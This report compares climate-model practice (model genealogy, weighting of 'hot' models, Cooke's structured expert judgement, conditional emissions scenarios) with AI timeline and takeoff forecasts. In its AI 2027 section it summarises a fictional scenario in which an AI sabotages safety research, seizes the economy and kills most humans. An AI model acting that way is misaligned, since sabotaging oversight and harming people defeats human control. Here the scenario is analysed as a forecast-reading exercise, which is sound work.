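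Related models also produce similar results. *Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) grouped models by their patterns of temperature or rainfall. It found that models were very similar if they came from the same institution, used versions of the same atmosphere component, or were successive versions of one model. A follow-up, *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, found that most models in the fifth round were strongly tied to their predecessors.

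A simple formula shows how much this matters. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, then *N* models are worth:

*effective number of models = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)*

Kuma and colleagues cite an estimate that 24 models from the third round were equivalent to only about 8 independent ones. In this formula, a correlation of just 0.09 is enough to cause that reduction, and adding more models of the same kind would never raise the effective number to 12. Averaging 8 independent models cuts the typical error to about a third of one model's error, whereas averaging 24 would cut it to about a fifth.

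A centre may copy a model because it is good, so copying isn't always a fault. Models can also agree because they are all close to the truth, and Kuma and colleagues point out that nobody can distinguish this from agreement due to copying by looking at the results alone. When they gave related models less weight, the averages changed substantially in some cases, and this explained part of the difference between the fifth and sixth rounds.

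### The models that warmed too much

In the sixth round, 18% of the models had a climate sensitivity above 5 °C, according to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022). More than a quarter were more sensitive than any model in the previous round. Evidence from observed warming, ancient climates and studies of physical processes supported a lower figure, and the IPCC put the likely range at 2.5 to 4 °C. The most sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those tested on the last ice age had trouble simulating it too. Part of the rise in sensitivity came from more realistic clouds over the Southern Ocean, so improving the clouds had made some models' overall warming less accurate.

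The IPCC had previously given every model equal weight. For its Sixth Assessment, it used three studies that gave more weight to models that matched observed warming, and combined them with a much simpler model set to the best estimate of climate sensitivity. This lowered the projected warming in 2100 by 0.2 to 0.7 °C, depending on the emissions scenario.

However, the IPCC published these adjusted results only for global temperature and sea level. Researchers who studied crops or heatwaves still had to use the models directly, and many kept averaging all of them. *Too Hot To Be True* (2022), a presentation from ISIMIP, a project that compares studies of climate impacts, warned that impacts appear earlier in simulations based on the sixth round.

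In *Climate simulations* (2022), Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues asked other researchers to follow the IPCC's example. Their article for Carbon Brief describes two ways to do this. Researchers can leave out models whose transient climate response is outside 1.4 to 2.2 °C, which reproduces the IPCC's global temperatures but discards 40% of the models. Or they can keep every model and compare the results when each reaches, say, 2 °C of warming, regardless of the year. A model that warms too fast may still simulate drought well in a world 2 °C warmer. *Bayesian weighting of climate models based on climate sensitivity* recommends a third way, which keeps the hot models but gives them less weight.

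Carbon Brief also wants to keep the hot models for studying unlikely but severe outcomes. That seems wise, because the limits on the transient response depend on estimates of past forcing. If Hansen and Kharecha are right that haze has hidden more warming than the IPCC estimates, the limits are too low and some of the discarded models may be more accurate.

### Dates from three AI models

Nobody has run a common experiment on the AI models that forecast full automation, so their published dates are based on different inputs and milestones. Davidson's model and *GATE* both calculate when AI could do every cognitive task. The closest milestone in the AI Futures Model is TED-AI, an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Davidson's milestone differs in requiring enough chips to run the AI at scale and in setting a lower standard of skill.

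| Forecast | Date |
|---|---|
| Davidson's model, his 2023 settings | 2040 |
| Davidson's model, newer data on computing power and algorithms | Late 2020s or early 2030s |
| *GATE*, median settings | 2034 |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's settings, January 2026 | Mid-2036 |
| Lifland's own median, January 2026 | January 2035 |
| Kokotajlo's own median, January 2026 | December 2030 |
| Lifland's and Kokotajlo's own medians, April 2026 | Mid-2033 and mid-2029 |
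| AI Futures Project's forecasters, November 2026 | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |

The AI Futures Project supplied the *GATE* date and both ranges for Davidson's model, so even this comparison comes largely from one of the competing teams.

In January 2026, Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts were four years apart although they used the same model. *GATE* and the updated version of Davidson's model differ by about as much, so the table can't show whether model design matters.

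Lifland explains on the AI Futures Project's blog why he and Kokotajlo disagree. For the Automated Coder milestone, he thinks the largest difference outside the model's settings is their intuition about how fast coding tools are improving. After that milestone, they disagree mainly because they chose different settings for how quickly AI's research taste improves. Kokotajlo used 3.0 and Lifland used 2.1, which he raised to 2.3 in August 2026 because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research.

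### What the AI models share

The three models also have common ancestors:

| | Davidson's model | *GATE* | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much effective compute AI needs | Estimates from the human brain | Estimates from the human brain | METR's time horizons, with coding uplift and revenue added in August 2026 |
| How automation spreads | Davidson's gap between a fifth of tasks and all of them | Davidson's gap | Coding first, then research taste |
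| How research improves software | A growth equation that allows for ideas getting harder to find | The same kind of equation | The same kind of equation |
| What Epoch AI contributed | The public version, and data for updates | The whole model | Revenue data and the capabilities index |

Open Philanthropy, the funder Cotra wrote for, also published Davidson's report and Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the brain's computing power. METR supplies the time horizons and the estimate of Anthropic's pace that moved the November forecasts, and it employs Cotra and Kwa, who built the simpler rival model. Sarma and colleagues warn that shared social networks and incentives can lead forecasters to make the same errors. The field is so small that their own review thanks both Cotra and Kokotajlo for feedback.

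Davidson's updated model bases its requirement for advanced AI on the brain, while the AI Futures Model bases its requirement on software tasks, so their agreement is still some evidence. But both depend on similar estimates of how fast computing power and algorithms are improving. If the errors of the three models had a correlation of 0.5, together they would provide as much evidence as one and a half independent models.

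Later papers can make the agreement look wider than it is by reusing an earlier forecast. In the AI Futures Project's forecasts, the median time from an Automated Coder to TED-AI ranges from 9 to 18 months, and the 90th percentile ranges from 3.6 to 15.5 years. Three recent papers on how to slow AI development, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), all use 18 months as an input. Because they take this figure from the AI Futures Project, they add no independent evidence about takeoff speed.

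*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* tests the 18-month takeoff it borrows by doubling it to 36 months. In its model, coordination between companies cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 4% with the longer takeoff, compared with 6% with the shorter one. The exact length of the takeoff therefore hardly matters for estimating the risk under coordination.

### A minimal common experiment

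A comparison of AI climate models offers a template for comparing timeline and takeoff models. *Introducing AIMIP* (Henn, 2026) describes eight simulations of the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, submitted by the research institute Ai2 and five other groups. The groups could train their models only on observations up to 2014, which left the last decade as a test. Most of the models simulated the average climate better than a conventional model did, but some greatly underestimated the warming trend. The organisers also had the models simulate a sudden warming of the whole ocean surface by 2 or 4 °C. The results diverged widely, and some looked physically impossible.

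The same design would suit AI forecasting models:

| Part of the experiment | What each team would do |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Use one set of yearly figures for chips, spending and research staff, with a fast and a slow path to 2040 |
| Cut-off date | Set every parameter from data up to the end of 2024, then forecast 2025 and 2026 |
| Milestones | Forecast an Automated Coder under one written definition, plus results that somebody has measured, such as time horizons on a fixed set of tasks |
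| Sudden change | Multiply the research workforce by 900 without adding chips, and report the pace of progress for two years |
| Output | Give 10%, 50% and 90% dates for each path, before any personal adjustments |

The sudden change serves the same purpose as quadrupling carbon dioxide in climate model tests. It would show how far extra AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips in each model.

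Even a crude version of the first row is informative. In the earlier time-horizon example, an Automated Coder was 9.4 doublings away, or 3.1 powers of ten of effective compute. At Epoch AI's growth rate, effective compute reaches about 1.5 × 10²⁹ in 2026, which is 5.3 powers of ten short of Cotra's medium anchor. Here is how long each gap would take to close on three common paths:

| Growth in effective compute from 2026 | Time-horizon rule | Cotra's medium anchor |
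|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 3.1 years | 5.3 years |
| Fivefold a year | 4.5 years | 7.6 years |
| Threefold a year | 6.6 years | 11.1 years |

The rule that starts from neurons always gives a wait 1.7 times as long as the rule that starts from software tasks. Both divide a gap by a growth rate, so they differ only in the size of the gap. Some of that difference comes from the milestones, because an Automated Coder is a narrower achievement than transformative AI. A model in which AI speeds up its own development would respond differently to a slowdown in chips, and running the same experiment on each model would show by how much.

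The held-back data would be an imperfect test because modellers already know roughly what happened in 2025 and 2026. Organisers could reduce this problem by also collecting forecasts for 2027 and publishing them before the year begins. One year can be long enough to separate good forecasts from bad ones, as it was for METR's long-run trend.

Sarma and colleagues recommend replicating the leading models, building competing models with different structures, and recording every model's assumptions in one place. As of November 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that runs the AI models with common inputs and definitions. It would cost far less than CMIP, which needs supercomputers, because anyone can run all three AI models on public websites. Getting the teams to agree on the inputs and definitions would be harder.

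Such an experiment still couldn't justify weighting AI models the way the IPCC weights climate models straight away. The IPCC could put less weight on the hot models because measured warming and ancient climates gave it a range for warming that didn't come from the models. AI forecasters have no independent range for the date of an Automated Coder, so they would first have to weight each model by how well it forecast the measured results for 2027.

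## Use structured expert judgement where models have gaps

Some quantities have no good model, such as the ice Antarctica will lose by 2100 or the date of an Automated Coder, so a government that needs a figure has to ask experts. It could average their answers, or it could weight experts by performance, as it can with models, by testing how well each one judges uncertainty. The most widely used formula for such weights is Cooke's classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke published in 1991.

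### Cooke's method with three experts

The organisers ask experts on the subject two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones the government wants answered. The calibration questions come from the same field, but the organisers know the answers, or soon will, and the experts don't. For calibration, one panel on ice sheets had to estimate how much ice Iceland's nine main ice caps had gained or lost in 2009–10.

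For each question an expert gives three figures. She thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the low figure, an even chance of being above or below the middle one, and a 5% chance of being above the high one. With 20 calibration questions, an expert who judges uncertainty perfectly should find, on average, 1 true value below her low figure, 9 between the low and middle figures, 9 between the middle and high ones, and 1 above. The organisers measure how far her actual counts are from this:

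*mismatch = 2 × sum over the four intervals of [count × ln(count ÷ expected count)]*

Suppose an expert, Chloe, has counts of 2, 9, 7 and 2. Her mismatch is 2 × (2 ln 2 + 9 ln 1 + 7 ln(7/9) + 2 ln 2), or 2.03. By the standard chi-squared test, a perfect judge of uncertainty would have a mismatch at least this large 57% of the time by chance, so Chloe's accuracy score is 0.57. Another expert, Ben, has counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4. Eight true values fell outside his ranges, when about 2 should have, and his score is 0.006.

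An expert could get a good accuracy score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the organisers also reward narrow ones. For each question they mark out a scale slightly wider than all the experts' answers and the true value, then calculate:

*information = sum over the four intervals of [probability × ln(probability ÷ share of the scale)]*

If Chloe's figures are 30, 50 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, her information score is 0.1 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.3) + 0.9 × ln(0.45 ÷ 0.2), or 0.55. The organisers average this over the questions and multiply it by the accuracy score to get the weight. Anyone whose accuracy is below a cutoff, here 0.01, gets no weight. Here are the results for Chloe, Ben and a third expert, Anna, if the width of each expert's ranges never changes:

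| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Accuracy | Width from low to high figure | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 60% of the scale | 0.23 | 41% |
| Ben | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 20% of the scale | 1.15 | 0% |
| Chloe | 2, 9, 7, 2 | 0.57 | 40% of the scale | 0.55 | 59% |

Chloe gets more weight than Anna because both are accurate enough and Chloe's ranges are narrower. Suppose the target question is the chance of severe ice loss, and Anna says 20%, Ben 80% and Chloe 5%. The simple average is 35%. The weighted average is 0.41 × 20% + 0.59 × 5%, or 11%.

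The organisers should average the experts' probabilities, not the ends of their ranges. If one expert's range is 10 to 20 and another's is 80 to 90, averaging the ends gives 45 to 55, which neither expert believes. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”* (Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke, 2016) reports that averaging the ends failed the accuracy test at the usual 5% level in 18 of 33 past studies.

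### Twenty-two experts on the ice sheets

Ice sheets were a weak point of the sea-level projections of the 1990s, and models still simulate them poorly. For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer, Cooke and colleagues therefore consulted 22 experts at two-day workshops, one in Washington and one near London. The experts answered 16 calibration questions, then estimated how much snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea in Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would change sea level at four dates up to 2300. They made these estimates for warming of 2 °C and of 5 °C by 2100. The team specified temperatures instead of emissions so that the experts' views on climate sensitivity wouldn't affect their answers.

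The experts discussed the questions together, answered alone, and saw provisional results on the second day. Few changed their answers, but the discussion revealed that four had mistakenly counted all the ice that flows into the sea, although ice already resting below sea level raises the sea by less than its full volume. The team corrected the figures of one of the four, whose answers carried a large weight. It also left out two experts who had misread a definition or the baseline.

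Only eight experts passed the accuracy cutoff of 0.01. The accuracy scores differed by seven orders of magnitude and the information scores by a factor of three, so the weights depended mostly on accuracy. The cutoff that maximised the combination's score would have kept two experts. The team kept eight so that both workshops contributed, which lowered the score from 0.49 to 0.48.

These are the results for 2100, in centimetres above the level in 2000:

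| Warming by 2100 | Ice sheets, median | Ice sheets, 5% to 95% | All sources, median | All sources, 5% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 26 | 3 to 81 | 69 | 36 to 126 |
| 5 °C | 51 | 7 to 178 | 111 | 62 to 238 |

The experts who passed the test still disagreed, which an official who saw only the combined figure would miss. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024) reports that the two experts with the largest weights gave mean estimates of 79 and 43 centimetres for the ice sheets' contribution to sea level in the 5 °C world. Together they had more than half of the total weight. The 95th percentiles of all eight experts ranged from just under 1 metre to 2.1 metres.

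The team also asked the experts how likely bad outcomes were to occur together. For example, each expert estimated how likely melting in Greenland was to exceed their high figure if the flow of ice into the sea there had exceeded theirs. That chance would be 5% if the two were independent, but several experts thought it was much higher. When Kurowicka and colleagues included these answers, the estimated chance that the ice sheets add more than 2 metres to sea level by 2100 in the 5 °C world rose from 1% to almost 5%. An AI forecasting model that draws its uncertain inputs independently can understate the chance of extreme outcomes in the same way.

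The experts on the 2018 panel were more uncertain than those on a similar panel in 2012. Bamber and colleagues think this is probably because researchers had learned more about how ice sheets can become unstable. A government that pays for better research on AI takeoff should be prepared for experts' uncertainty to grow there too.

### What the IPCC did with the ice-sheet estimates

In its Sixth Assessment, the IPCC based its main sea-level projection only on processes it could model with at least medium confidence. For the highest emissions path, that projection's likely range in 2100 was 0.63 to 1.01 metres. The IPCC also published a low-confidence projection for the same path, which drew on the elicitation by Bamber and colleagues and on a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* gives the 83rd percentile of that projection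 as 1.61 metres, compared with 1.01 in the main one.

"Low confidence" in IPCC reports describes the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree, so a low-confidence outcome isn't necessarily improbable. The IPCC said in its summary for policymakers that it could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100. Keeping the low-confidence projections separate seems right to me, because a town raising an ordinary sea wall and an agency siting a nuclear power station can each choose the figure that suits the consequences of being wrong. A single blended range would have hidden how much of the upper end came from expert judgement.

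### What critics say about the weights

Cooke and a colleague originally tested the method by comparing weighted combinations with simple averages. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that they judged both by the method's own score and calculated that score on the same questions they had used to set the weights. The comparison therefore favoured the weighted combinations.

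Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke answer by citing a later test on 62 studies, in which other researchers set the weights using some of the calibration questions and scored the results on the rest. Across every possible split, the weighted combinations did better overall. This test deals with the second problem, though it still used the method's own score. It also can't show that an expert who gave good estimates of Iceland's ice in 2010 will give good estimates of Antarctica's in 2100, and nobody will know that for decades.

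Other comparisons are less favourable to weighting. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites one study in which weighted combinations were more informative but less well calibrated than simple averages, and another in which the two did about equally well. The paper also reports a new comparison of three ways of combining experts, made while planning a trial of a test for motor neurone disease. One of the three was SHELF, in which the experts discuss their answers and agree on what an impartial observer would believe. SHELF did best, but all three beat the individual experts. This was a single elicitation, so I wouldn't conclude that SHELF is better in general. For AI forecasting, the advantage of a group over one person matters more than SHELF's lead over the other methods.

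The scores are also noisy. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration between experts, while studies typically use about ten questions. In the example above, if one more true value had fallen below Chloe's low figure instead of just above it, her accuracy score would have dropped to 0.27 and her weight would have fallen from 59% to 40%. The method is much better at identifying someone like Ben than at ranking Anna and Chloe.

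Even with good weights, analysts have to turn each expert's three figures into a full range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* found that estimates of Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise depend considerably on how analysts interpret the experts' answers, especially at the extremes, where governments most need elicitation.

### Surveys and panels of AI experts

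Surveys of AI researchers skip the calibration questions. The best known come from the research group AI Impacts, whose 2023 survey produced median dates of 2047 and 2116 for two milestones that sound much alike. Sarma and colleagues report that the corresponding dates a year earlier were 2060 and 2164, so one median moved by 13 years and the other by 48. They add that different framings of the same milestone can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

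A survey can't show why someone gave two such different dates, whereas the ice-sheet workshops revealed that four experts had interpreted a quantity differently. Surveys also count every answer equally, and a larger sample doesn't help if most respondents share the same mistake.

The Forecasting Research Institute puts similar questions to a standing panel of experts and to superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Under the panel's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

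Those dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median panellist gave an 80% chance. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly:

*0.8 × 0.5 = 40%*

Without the condition, the median date would be later than 2050. An official who quotes 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not has misread the result.

The panel's record so far suggests that its dates are too late. The institute says recent benchmark results imply that the median expert substantially underestimates progress (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026)). The superforecasters have also been too cautious about AI. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, they expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost less than GPT-4 had probably already cost in 2022.

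These misses are evidence about the panel's calibration, and they are mostly in the same direction. But they don't show how far to shift the 2050 date. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone who is good at short, well-defined questions may still be bad at predicting when AI will reach human level.

### Modellers as uncalibrated experts

AI timeline models also use expert elicitation, though their builders rarely call it that. When Kokotajlo assumes that an Automated Coder needs a coding uplift of 20, he is answering a target question as the only expert. He and Lifland chose different values for how quickly AI's research taste improves, as two experts on a panel might. Neither had to answer calibration questions first, and there is no formula for deciding whose value an official should use.

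Davidson and Houlden interviewed five AI researchers, who gave much higher estimates of the speed-up when asked about each source of speed separately than when asked directly. The AI Impacts survey had a similar wording effect. A calibration test might have shown which way of asking gave better answers.

The AI Futures Project is well placed to take such a test, because its forecasters already give dates for 10%, 50% and 90%. They also have at least one resolved result, because METR's estimate implied a speed-up that their model had given less than a 4% chance. Even with a perfectly calibrated model, about one result in 25 would fall in the top 4% of its forecasts, so a single miss is weak evidence of poor calibration, and nobody has asked the further questions needed to test it.

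### Calibration questions for AI

Good calibration questions need answers that arrive soon and resemble the inputs to the models. Here are some candidates:

| Question | Model input it resembles | When the answer arrives |
|---|---|---|
| How much computation will the largest training run of next year use? | Growth in effective compute | In about a year |
| What will a company's next model score on the Epoch Capabilities Index? | The trend in AI's abilities | Within months |
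| What speed-up did a finished but unpublished trial of coding tools find? | Coding uplift | At once |
| How much will a leading AI company earn next year? | The revenue at which an Automated Coder arrives | In about a year |
| How much slower does a research team work with half its chips? | How far AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips | After an experiment |

Questions about unpublished results are the quickest to score, but the organisers must be sure that no expert has seen the data. Employees of AI companies often have private information about the next model, so the organisers would have to excuse them from those questions or ask different ones. Williams and colleagues cite advice to prefer questions about the future to ones about the past.

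The bigger difficulty is that the answers to many AI questions share a cause, while the accuracy score assumes that each question is a separate test. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) simulates this dependence and finds that the usual test wrongly rejects up to 68% of well-calibrated experts, when it should reject 5%. It also finds that the 18 to 21 questions in three real studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

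For experts who give low, middle and high figures, Calleo derives a limit:

*effective number of questions < 3.7 ÷ lowest correlation between any two questions*

If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.5, no number of questions is worth more than about seven independent ones. Twenty questions about next year's benchmark scores could easily be that correlated. Someone who expected METR's time horizon to keep doubling every seven months would have forecast too low for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but both errors would have come from one mistake about the pace of progress. The organisers should therefore mix questions about chips, revenue, experiments and benchmarks, and correct the scores for any remaining correlation.

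Nobody seems to have weighted AI forecasters by Cooke's method yet. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the subject, relative to superforecasters, who are skilled at forecasting. In the institute's panel this choice makes little difference, since the two groups' medians are three years apart. Weighting matters much more between individuals. If one forecaster gives a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028 and another gives 5%, equal weights produce 27.5%, while weights of nine to one produce 45.5% or 9.5%, depending on which forecaster gets the larger weight.

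A government could start by putting about 20 questions on 2027 to the modellers, the survey respondents and the superforecasters before the year begins, then score the answers in early 2028. It should publish the simple average beside the weighted one, because so few questions can't rank good forecasters reliably, though they can be enough to identify people who, like Ben, are far too confident.

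## Read scenarios as conditional statements

A scenario describes what would follow if certain things happened, whereas experts on a panel give probabilities. Readers often drop the "if". The statement "if emissions follow this pathway, the planet will be 3.3 °C warmer in 2100" can be correct even if people go on to emit far less. Without the condition, whether the statement is correct also depends on what people emit.

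To get from the first statement to the second, somebody has to estimate how likely each pathway is:

*chance of passing 3 °C = sum over pathways of (chance of the pathway × chance of passing 3 °C on it)*

Climate modellers supply only the second factor. The table shows three of the seven pathways for the seventh round of CMIP. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, calculated the warming with a simple climate model:

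| Pathway | What governments do | Carbon dioxide emitted, 2024–2100 | Warming by 2100 (5% to 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Roll back their present climate policies | 3,820 billion tonnes | 3.3 °C (2.6 to 4.4) |
| Medium | Keep the policies of 2025 | 2,810 billion tonnes | 2.9 °C (2.2 to 3.9) |
| Low | Strengthen policy quickly | 670 billion tonnes | 1.8 °C (1.3 to 2.7) |

If we read these ranges as smooth curves, the chance of passing 3 °C by 2100 is roughly 75% on the High pathway, 40% on the Medium one and 2% on the Low one. If these were the only possible pathways, an official who gave them probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% would get a 36% chance of passing 3 °C. A colleague who agrees about the physics but expects stronger climate policy, and gives them 5%, 35% and 60%, would get 19%.

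Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) chose not to settle that disagreement when they designed the pathways in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They required every pathway to be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible, but gave no probabilities because such estimates need subjective judgements that researchers don't widely share. They expect the highest and lowest pathways to be less likely than those in between, but warn against treating the Medium pathway as the most likely.

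### How a high-emissions case became "business as usual"

Many readers did assign a probability to an earlier pathway, RCP8.5 (representative concentration pathway 8.5). The number is the pathway's forcing in 2100 in watts per square metre, a little over twice the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. RCP8.5 was published in 2011 as a high-emissions case, with no effort to limit emissions and a dramatic expansion of coal. According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a Canadian research centre, scientific and popular writers then widely described it as business as usual.

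The label "business as usual" presented a conditional scenario as a forecast. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, observed that a sizeable share of recent climate impact studies had focused on RCP8.5, and that the label made it sound like the likely result if society made no concerted effort to cut emissions. A study could calculate the impacts of RCP8.5 correctly and still mislead a reader who took the label literally.

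In the *Nature* comment *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, arguing that more realistic baselines make for better policy. The climate scientist Michael Mann (2020) objected the same day in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, complaining that a newspaper article dismissing the need for rapid cuts had relied on an earlier version of their argument. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the term "business as usual", as the IPCC had already suggested, but thought that a campaign that only changed the wording would achieve little.

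The main defence of RCP8.5 came a few months later, in Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy's *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). They found that the scenario's total emissions were within 1% of the historical total and that, up to 2050, it best matched the policies governments had adopted or announced. They also considered its emissions in 2100 still highly plausible.

The match with the past is weak evidence, because all the pathways start from the same present and spread apart gradually. The match up to 2050 is better evidence. But when researchers applied the same approach to the next generation of pathways, two middle ones fitted near-term emissions much better than SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. Even a perfect match in 2050 would be little evidence about 2100, when emissions reach about 126 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year on SSP5-8.5, compared with 34 billion on the Medium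 pathway. The defence is therefore stronger for planning to 2050, the period for which Schwalm and colleagues thought RCP8.5 most useful, than for planning to 2100.

The newest set of pathways has no equivalent of RCP8.5. Van Vuuren and colleagues judge that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies, and recent emissions have grown more slowly. Their High pathway, meant to be as high as plausible, assumes half as much carbon dioxide as SSP5-8.5 over the rest of the century. Hausfather ran both through the same climate model and got 3.3 °C of warming for High and 4.7 °C for SSP5-8.5. The difference comes from the assumed emissions, not from a lower estimate of how much carbon dioxide warms the planet.

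SSP5-8.5 produces roughly 1.7 °C more warming than today's policies would. Hausfather attributes only about 0.7 °C of that difference to real progress in cutting emissions. The rest arises because SSP5-8.5 was never particularly likely.

The High pathway doesn't set an upper limit on warming either. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* explains that warming could easily exceed 4 °C if the climate is more sensitive than the best estimate, or if warming makes land and oceans absorb less carbon dioxide. Temperatures on this pathway also keep rising after 2100.

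In earlier rounds of the climate model comparison project CMIP, modelling centres started from a set concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. For CMIP7, the organisers ask centres that can to start from emissions and calculate the concentration themselves. Those projections are conditional on emissions rather than concentrations, so their range of warming includes uncertainty about how much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air.

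The emissions figures also depend on the assumption that climate change does no damage to farming, energy use or economic growth. The modelling teams left the damage out because other researchers use the projections to calculate it and would otherwise count it twice. The assumption matters most on the High pathway, where the damage would be largest.

### What AI 2027 claimed

*AI 2027* is harder to read as a conditional statement because its writers offered it as their best guess and gave it two endings. Lifland explained how they built it in AXRP's *50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview published in August 2026 but evidently recorded some months earlier. When the scenario came out, the whole team considered 2027 the most likely year or close to it, though Kokotajlo's median was already later.

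The story splits in 2027, when OpenBrain's staff notice signs that its AI is sabotaging AI safety research, and a committee of company leaders and officials votes on whether to keep racing China. In one ending, OpenBrain races on, the AI gains control of the economy, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months, switches to a safer method of development, and ends up with AI that does what its developers intended.

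Lifland says the team wrote the second ending to show what success would look like and which decisions would lead to it, and because it worried that a single ending would make the writers look more certain than they were. But he doesn't consider it a plan, because the company gets lucky. The writers also tried a version in which making AI safe took much longer than a few months, but they couldn't find a course of international politics that seemed realistic.

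The timeline and takeoff models published with the story didn't generate it either. Lifland says that the team built them late in the project, and moving the story to 2028 or making the takeoff twice as slow would have meant a lot of rewriting. The models influenced the spacing of some milestones, but the writers mostly used them to explain their reasoning. An official who sees the charts beside the story could easily assume that the models predicted it.

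### A forecast reported as a delayed doomsday

The story got much more attention than the team expected, and Lifland thinks its name encouraged readers to focus on the date. When the team published its new model in December 2025, journalists reported the later dates as if the event itself had been postponed, when only the forecasters' estimate had changed. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a delayed "doom timeline", and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* said the forecasters were backpedalling.

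eWeek also reported that the team had thought fully autonomous coding would *likely* arrive by 2027. This confuses the most likely year with a year by which something is likely to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities for the arrival of a milestone:

| Year | Chance of arriving that year | Chance of having arrived by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 16% | 36% |
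| 2029 | 12% | 48% |
| 2030 | 8% | 56% |
| Later or never | 44% | – |

The most likely year for the milestone is 2027, with a 20% chance, but the median is 2030. A journalist who compared the most likely year in last year's forecast with the median in this year's would report a three-year delay even if the forecast hadn't changed.

Other reports changed the content of the forecast. The AI Futures Project lists an *Inc.* article whose headline said an expert had predicted that AI would end humanity in 2027. In the scenario, that happens in 2030, and in only one of the two endings. *The Independent* described 2027 as the most likely year, but it also quoted Kokotajlo saying that the team's timelines were already longer than that when the scenario was published. That correction appeared in the article but not in its headline.

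The actual change was smaller. Lifland said in the interview that the most likely year for AGI was still around 2028 or 2029. Within a year, the forecasters had moved their dates earlier again.

### Why detail lowers the probability

Each detail in a story is another thing that has to happen. If a story has ten independent steps and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all of them happen is:

*0.8¹⁰ = 0.107*

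If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance, the chance of the whole story is about 11%. But the steps in a good scenario usually aren't independent, because earlier events make later ones more likely. In *AI 2027*, for example, China steals OpenBrain's model because it has become so valuable. If the first step has an 80% chance and each of the other nine has a 95% chance once the earlier steps have happened, the chance of the whole story is about 50%. A reader should therefore ask how likely each step is given the steps before it.

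Some details of *AI 2027* seemed unlikely even to its writers. They had to choose one set of goals for the AI, and Lifland recalls giving that choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He puts the chance that an AI with the wrong goals would kill all humans below 50%, though many of the writers were close to 50% when they published. By these estimates, the extinction ending that most readers remember had roughly a 50% chance even if everything before it came true.

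Choosing the most likely event at every point causes the opposite problem. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likeliest outcome would leave it out every time, yet over two years the chance of at least one such event is:

*1 − 0.97²⁴ = 52%*

A story without surprises would therefore also be unrepresentative. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably should have included more surprises, though each would have given critics another unlikely event to attack.

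Detail also makes a story more persuasive. Lifland says readers find a scenario more pressing than an abstract argument, and he credits much of the success of *AI 2027* to Scott Alexander, who rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. An official can correct for this by restating the scenario as a broader claim. "AI automates most AI research before 2030" is much more likely than the particular chain of events in *AI 2027*, and is enough to justify preparing.

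The CMIP7 pathways mostly avoid this problem, although they also come with stories about population, trade and economic growth. Van Vuuren and colleagues call those stories illustrative, because many different societies could produce the same emissions. The teams tried two very different stories for the High pathway, regional rivalry and fossil-fuelled growth, and both gave similar emissions. A climate model takes emissions and land use as inputs, so its projection can still be useful even if the story behind them is wrong.

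### When a forecast changes what it predicts

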